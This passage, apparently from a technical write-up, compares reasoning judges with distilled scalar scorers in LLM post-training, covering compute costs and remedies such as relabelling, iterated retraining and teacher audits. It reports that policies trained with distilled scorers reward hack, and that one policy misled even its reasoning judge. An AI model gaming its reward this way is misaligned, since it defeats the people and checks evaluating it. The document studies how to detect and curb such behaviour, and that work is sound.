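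In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the non-reasoning judges needed one or two training passes over 164,000 labels, at about 10 hours per pass on eight A100s, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. A single policy run reserved 3,840 GPU-hours for the reasoning judge. Even counting labelling, for which the paper gives no GPU-hour figure, the non-reasoning judges would probably have saved more compute in one run than they took to produce, if the policies they trained had been any good.

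### Old labels and new answers

Those non-reasoning judges were students of the kind described here, and every policy trained with them ended up reward hacking. Poor agreement with the teacher doesn't obviously explain this, since training on the teacher's labels raised the 14B student's agreement score from 41.7 to 87.8. An 8B pairwise student chose the same answer as the teacher in 90% of comparisons, and the policy trained with it also failed.

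The scorer was tested on answers from the same pool of models as its training answers, but a policy keeps producing new kinds of answers as it trains. If no labelled answer contains a certain trick, the labels do not determine how the scorer will rate it, and the policy's training will reinforce the trick if the scorer happens to rate it highly.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges that do reason. The researchers trained judges on answers from a Llama 3 model, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-1.7B, the last of which was the policy. Every judge improved on new answers from the same model, but the judges trained on Llama 3 or Qwen3-8B answers did not improve results on the downstream tasks.

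However, old answers cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiments with gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, the 4B and 8B reasoning students learned from the same old answers as the non-reasoning students, but their rewards tracked the teacher's scores for much longer. Writing an analysis seems to help a judge apply what it has learned to unfamiliar answers, and a distilled scalar scorer loses that benefit because it doesn't write one.

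A judge that writes no reasoning can still provide a useful reward over a short training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematical problems for 100 steps. The judge, a 26B model that writes no text, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and this probability was the reward. They had adjusted these probabilities beforehand using 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Training raised the policy's MATH500 score from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained with the answer key. Random rewards raised the score by only 0.65 points.

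They also checked the judge on all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. Its probabilities were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary single-token judge built on the same base model, and the gap between reward and actual correctness did not widen as training went on. On problems that the policy usually fails, though, the judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, when only 17% were.

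This judge was not distilled from a reasoning judge, so the result shows only that a single forward pass can be enough for such a run. The run was also a twelfth as long as those with gpt-oss-120b, and a policy has less opportunity to persuade a judge with mathematical answers than with open-ended ones. The judge was also large, using about 15 times as many FLOPs to read a token as the 1.7B policy uses to write one.

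### Relabelling during training

The most direct remedy is to have the teacher periodically label a sample of fresh rollouts, then train the scorer on them before the run continues. In the example with an 8B scorer, relabelling 5% of a million comparisons takes 3.2 GPU-hours, and training on the new labels takes another 4. That raises the total from 41 to 49 GPU-hours, still below the judge's 63. At about 15%, distillation no longer saves GPU-hours. With a 2B scorer, the teacher could relabel more than half of the comparisons before distillation took more GPU-hours than the judge. These estimates leave out time spent waiting for the new labels and any further training on the old ones.

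*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining in simulations, using one reward model in place of the true preferences. Reward hacking decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some reward hacking always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it limits how far the policy can improve.

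RecGPT-V2 describes a similar cycle, which it calls a "flywheel". The policy writes new outputs, the multi-step judge grades them, the scorer learns from the grades, and the policy trains on the updated scores. The paper predicts that the cycle will keep improving without further human labels, but its comparison of reward models doesn't measure the gain from successive rounds.

Two other methods update the scorer without asking the teacher for new labels:

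- *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the scorer on the old labels at regular intervals. Answers that the current policy is more likely to write than the original one get more weight. This improved results in summarisation and chat, but it requires knowing how likely the original policy was to write each answer. It also cannot supply labels for a trick that no old answer contains.
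- One baseline in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the scorer on the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts in each group. This costs no labelling at all, but the scorer is learning from its own ranking, so an answer that it overrates can enter the training data as a winner.

### Auditing with the teacher

A developer can also use the teacher only to check the scorer, comparing their judgments on a small sample of fresh rollouts and stopping the run or starting to relabel if they disagree too often. With 500 comparisons and a normal disagreement rate of 10%, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, so a rise to 15% would be easy to detect. At 0.23 seconds of GPU time per judgment, each audit takes about two minutes on one H100. Sampling extra comparisons from the highest-scoring rollouts would make the audit more sensitive, since training reinforces those answers.

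The gpt-oss-120b experiments show that such an audit can work. With the non-reasoning students, the teacher's scores on new prompts revealed the reward hacking, so a developer tracking those scores could have stopped training near their peak and kept that version of the policy.

An audit fails when the policy has found answers that also mislead the teacher, as the Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge did. Relabelling would then teach the scorer to reward those answers, so someone also has to read a sample of the policy's answers. Reading 100 takes a few hours and no GPU time.
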